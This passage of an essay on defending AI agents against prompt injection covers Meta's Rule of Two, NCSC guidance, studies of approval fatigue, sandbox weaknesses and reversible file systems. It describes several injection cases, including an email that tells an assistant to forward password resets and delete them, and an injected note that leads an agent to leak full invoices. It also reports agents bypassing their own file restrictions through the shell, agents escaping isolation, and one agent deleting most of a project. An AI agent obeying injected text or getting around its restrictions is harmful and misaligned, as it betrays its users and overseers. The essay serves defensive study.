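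In one of Willison's examples, an email contains instructions for an assistant to forward the user's password reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. Removing the agent's ability to send data out prevents the forwarding but not the deletion. Willison acknowledges this gap in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), where he welcomes a broader rule from Meta.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

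- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes deleting a file or moving money. If a task needs all three properties, the agent must have supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

The inbox agent could give up property A by reading only mail from trusted senders. A stranger's injection would then never reach the model, though one from a friend's hijacked account would. Without B, the agent would work in a test mailbox that contains nothing important, which is safe but doesn't get anyone's mail answered. Most people would probably restrict C, so that the agent reads everything but needs approval before it sends or deletes. Compared with an agent that follows only Willison's rule, it would fare like this:

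| Attack | Agent with no way to send data out | Agent that needs approval to send or delete |
|---|---|---|
| Forward invoices to a stranger | Stopped | Stopped if the user refuses |
| Delete the mailbox | Not stopped | Stopped if the user refuses |
| Leave an urgent email out of the summary | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Willison's one objection to Meta's rule was that its diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe, even though an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every system that matters to the user, so an agent without B can change only unimportant things. Meta also replaced the word "safe" with "lower risk". Under Ayzenberg's reading of B, the rule covers file deletion, but only if the developer has recognised that the files matter.

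An agent may also change which two properties it has during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with open internet access and no private data, then switches off outside communication before opening internal systems. The switch has to be permanent because any injected text is still in the context. This resembles the fences in Dongol's proof, which withdraw tools once an agent reads untrusted text.

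### The NCSC and the Frontier Model Forum

David C of the NCSC tells developers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who emails the user can't read the user's calendar, so an agent reading that email shouldn't be able to read it either. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent the agent from offering the stranger a free hour for a meeting. David C also recommends logging tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed calls may reveal the attack.

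In May 2026 the agency said that an agent is not ready for deployment if its operators can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. On 20 August, after several incidents of AI models acting without authorisation, it issued interim advice calling for sandboxing, human oversight and tight control of access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that organisations should first decide how much autonomy, if any, the agent needs.

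Sometimes an organisation shouldn't use an agent at all, as David C suggests for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk. For example, a company that wants an agent to read suppliers' invoices and pay them can cap the daily total and restrict payments to known accounts. If the largest loss still possible would ruin the company, and tighter limits would make the agent pointless, it should leave payments to people and ordinary software. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the NCSC and agencies from three other countries, suggests that organisations also consider simplifying or dropping low-value repetitive work instead of giving it to an agent.

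The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, divides the work of securing agents among four groups in its June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Developers should anticipate how people will deploy their models and defend them against injection and poisoned memory. Deployers, who offer an agent to users, should sandbox it, restrict its rights, watch for unusual behaviour and keep logs where appropriate. Third parties such as online shops may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do. Users choose an agent's tasks and permissions, and broader permissions increase the possible damage.

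This division makes sense because each group controls different parts of the system. But the list defines the providers of tools and agent frameworks without giving them a task, even though they were responsible for preventing many of the flaws in MCP servers. The division also fits companies better than individuals. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is both deployer and user, and may not know how to do the deployer's part.

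### How much human approval catches

The Rule of Two often requires asking the user for approval, so its protection depends on how carefully people read these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands.

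Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many similar requests stop examining them.

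The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic wants customers to use auto mode, so it has an interest in this result, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because the projects weren't their own. But a fall from 17% to 5% within the same study is harder to explain that way.

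Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant permission prompts, but he wants more independent evidence that it stops prompt injection. He describes a software package whose instructions say to download some model files with a second package before running the tests. The command looks routine, but the second package steals data. A classifier or person who sees only the command has little evidence that it is dangerous. Auto mode reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since it let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

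Some approval requests omit what the user needs to know. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injected note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into `report.csv` and ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless. Even if the user has to approve the exact message, they will catch the problem only if they open the attachment and notice that it contains the full invoices.

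Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers twelve requests each, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
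| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but decisions took about twice as long. With only 20 people in each group, the final improvement, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be due to chance. Since half the requests were unsafe, the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than someone who encounters one attack a year.

**Standing rules.** Another way to reduce fatigue is to let users set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions. People who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions. Those who first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting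 and private data blocked only about 40%, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved most of what the assistant asked for. Some of these approvals may have reflected what people wanted. Nearly everyone allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome.

Approval records are therefore poor evidence of what users want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may be tired or in a hurry. Yet by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

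Human review still has some value. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute found human review critical to limiting the damage in its test case. The evidence as a whole favours asking for approval rarely, only for actions that matter, and showing the reviewer what each action would do. It gives little support to relying on an approval prompt alone to stop a stranger's email from getting an agent to access a company's bank account.

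### When the boundary itself has flaws

Sandboxes and relays are programs too, so a sceptic can object that containment only moves the flaws elsewhere. OpenClaw's container settings, for example, could give an attacker access to the whole disk. Researchers have also published vulnerabilities in the sandboxes of coding agents, including some that let commands reach files outside the sandbox.

The usual reply is that a small, simple boundary is easier to verify than a whole agent. Researchers have formally verified the seL4 kernel, for example, but nobody can prove that a model will ignore every hostile email. Flaws in a boundary are also of an ordinary kind that developers know how to find and patch.

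How hard a boundary is to verify depends on what it has to decide as well as on its size. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter that judged shell commands by their text, as OpenClaw's did, misjudged what a command would do. A file-system rule that protects one folder applies to every command, so it doesn't need a list of commands.

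Many sandboxes depend on complex software. A container shares the operating system's kernel with the rest of the machine, so its isolation depends on the kernel working correctly. Linux's source code runs to tens of millions of lines, although any one machine uses only part of it. A virtual machine has its own kernel and usually exposes less to attack, but it has flaws too.

The agent may also work around a restriction without any attacker. In 77 of the reports, agent software restricted its own tools for reading and writing files but left a way around those restrictions through the shell. An agent that couldn't open a file with the proper tool could print the file's contents with a shell command. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents reached outside systems, so a boundary must also hold against the agent.

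The objection does show that containment can guarantee a limit on the loss only if the boundary works. To exceed that limit, an attacker needs both an injection that misleads the model and a way through the boundary. If the first works 2% of the time and the second 1%, and they are independent, both work only 0.02% of the time. If the sandbox has a known, unpatched flaw, however, the second figure may be close to 100%.

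### What containment costs

Each permission an owner takes away from an agent also rules out some legitimate work. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. An injection can still distort an answer, but stealing data becomes much harder. According to Willison, OpenAI's head of security says the mode removes some functions and is meant for people at higher risk, not for everyone. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar problem with permissions that expire after each task, which are awkward for an agent that has to update a calendar from the inbox every morning.

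People remove restrictions that are too tight. In reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, and some products then offered to rerun the failed command without the sandbox. Of six major coding agents, three made the sandbox optional, two had this kind of fallback and one had no sandbox. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

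Sandboxes also don't protect the files inside them, which are often the ones the user cares about. Most of the harm in these 290 reports came from mistakes, and prompt injection was a cause in only 21. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks with known outcomes, 40% caused losses that nobody could fully reverse.

Making actions reversible can be more useful than forbidding them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command changed and undo it, and the user reviews the result once at the end. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of eleven tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents did as well with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less often.

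Undoing a change doesn't help once a secret has leaked, so YoloFS asks for permission before an agent reads sensitive files. The inbox agent could work similarly, with a trash folder that only the owner can empty. It could then tidy the mailbox without asking, leaving the owner more attention for reviewing messages before they are sent, since they can't be taken back afterward.
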